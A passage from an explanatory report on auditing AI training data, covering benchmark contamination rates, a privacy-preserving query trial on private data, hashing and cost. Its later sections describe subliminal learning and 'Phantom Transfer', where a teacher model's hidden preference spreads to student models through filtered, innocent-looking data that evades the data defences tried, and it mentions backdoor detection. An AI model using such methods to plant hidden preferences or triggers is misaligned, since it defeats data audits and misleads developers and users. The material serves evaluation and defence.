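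The table gives the percentage of dirty questions in five tests, using figures from Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*. DCLM-baseline is an open dataset for training models. The other columns are releases of Common Crawl, labelled by year and week.

| Test | DCLM-baseline | CC-2025-18 | CC-2025-21 | CC-2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 28.4 | 11.5 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
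| SQuAD (reading) | 40.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 74.2 | 7.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 13.3 |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

One release contained 0.7 percent of GSM8K, and the next contained 74.2 percent. A customer who doesn't know which releases OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra can't tell whether they contained almost none of GSM8K or most of it.

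The zeros for SWE-bench are misleading because the monitor searches for the text of the questions, while the models that recalled fixes had probably learned them from the projects' own code. A zero means only that these collections contain no exact copies of the questions.

Anyone can submit a test to the monitor. The insurer could submit the old loss adjusters' examination, which is already public, but it should not upload its private test.

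### Asking questions about data nobody may see

A provider could also let outsiders query its private data without seeing it. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a trial of this. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, acted as the provider and hosted the data. OpenMined, a non-profit foundation, supplied the software, PySyft. The UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, gave advice and contributed a non-public dataset with many documents on sensitive biology.

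The outside evaluator received mock data with the same structure as the real data but invented contents, then wrote a query and tried it on the mock data. EleutherAI reviewed the code, ran it on more than 200,000 real documents without showing them to the evaluator, and checked the results before releasing a summary.

The query searched the data for information about three fairly harmless biological agents, used as stand-ins for dangerous ones. It ranked documents with a standard formula that gives more weight to words that are frequent in a document and rare elsewhere. For the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, 79 percent of the documents it returned were relevant, and it found 79 percent of the relevant ones. For RSV, a respiratory virus, only 11 percent of the documents it returned were relevant, and it found 60 percent of the relevant ones.

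The trial showed that the procedure works, but that a badly chosen search term can miss many relevant documents. The organisers could calculate how many it missed because they knew which documents were relevant, but an outsider searching a real provider's data would not know that. The trial was also tiny; OLMo 2's training data contains about 16,000 times as many documents.

OpenMined also acknowledges that evaluators need a way to verify that the provider ran the approved query on the promised data. An evaluator could include a few queries with known answers, such as a count of pages the provider has admitted using. These would catch a provider that used the wrong dataset, but not one that had removed only the embarrassing documents.

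### What it would cost, and who would have to reveal what

Computing cost is a weak objection to exact searches. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on a single large machine, and the index was 44 percent of the size of the text. Ten trillion tokens of English take up roughly 40 terabytes, so at that rate a provider would need about 44 days on one such machine and 18 terabytes of storage to index them. This would cost very little compared with training. Staff time would cost more than the computing, because someone has to check that each query and its results reveal no personal data or trade secrets.

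Privacy is harder to solve because both sides have something to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators need to keep their test questions private, just as providers need to keep their data private. The EleutherAI trial protected only the data, since EleutherAI read the evaluator's code. If the insurer used the same method to ask OpenAI whether its private test had leaked, the query would reveal the test to OpenAI.

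The insurer could partly solve this problem by sending OpenAI hashes, which are scrambled fingerprints of short passages from its questions. OpenAI could fingerprint its training data in the same way and count the matches. It would learn which passages it already had, but could not read the others. This would find only exact copies, because changing a single word changes the fingerprint.

Bucknall and colleagues also note that looking up particular items is probably not enough for an open-ended search for harmful content. Searching for an unknown trigger is open-ended in this way. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that evaluators should also get access to a model's internal calculations, which could help them detect backdoors. But they warn that such remote access gives attackers a new way to steal the model.

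### Data that looks harmless

Even full access to the training data might not reveal everything it teaches. In a set of experiments that Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, a model's preference passed to another model through lists of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated it as follows:

1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
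2. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without telling it about cats.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal, and it often said "cat".

A person reading the 10,000 lists would have found only numbers.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. It disappeared when they updated all the student's weights instead of training only LoRA's two thin blocks. It also usually required the same standing instructions in training and testing. One student, trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, named wolves 50 percent of the time when the instructions matched. Without the instructions in the test, that fell to 13 percent, not far above an untrained student's 9 percent.

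Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the claim that LoRA itself is the cause. With about 25,800 number sequences, a student whose weights were all updated named cats 3 percent of the time, while one trained with the thinnest possible LoRA blocks did so 87 percent of the time. But penalties that kept the weights close to their starting point also strengthened the effect. So did more data, and with far more data the effect appeared even without LoRA. Their account is more convincing because they adjusted the speed of training separately for each setting. It suggests that a provider can't rule out the effect just by avoiding LoRA.

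The number experiments work best when the teacher and student start from the same base model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) removed most of that restriction by using short answers to everyday questions instead of numbers. A teacher model with a hidden preference for the United Kingdom wrote the answers, and filters removed any that mentioned the country or seemed to favour it. Students from other model families, including GPT-4.1, still picked up the preference. None of the 11 defences the researchers tried on the data stopped the transfer consistently. One defence gave a model a full description of the trick and had it remove suspicious answers, and another had a model rewrite every answer.

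These answers showed more signs of the preference than the lists of numbers did. Feng and colleagues report that later researchers found traces of it that people and models could often spot. For example, the informed filter removed an answer that listed "bin liners", the British term for trash bags, among the things people forget for a party. Inspection can catch some of this material, but in these experiments it didn't catch enough to prevent the effect.

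An outsider would struggle to use this method on a large pretraining set. Draganov and colleagues found that its strength depended on the share of altered answers, whereas the 250-document result depended on the number of documents. Altering 2,000 answers in a set of 5,000 worked as well as altering 4,000 in 10,000. The risk is greater in the smaller datasets used for post-training, especially where another model wrote most of the examples.

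The same applies to the synthetic data in GPT-6 Astra's training set. If one of the models that wrote it had an unwanted preference, reading the text might not reveal that preference. An investigator would at least know which models to test if there were a record of which model wrote each document and under what instructions.
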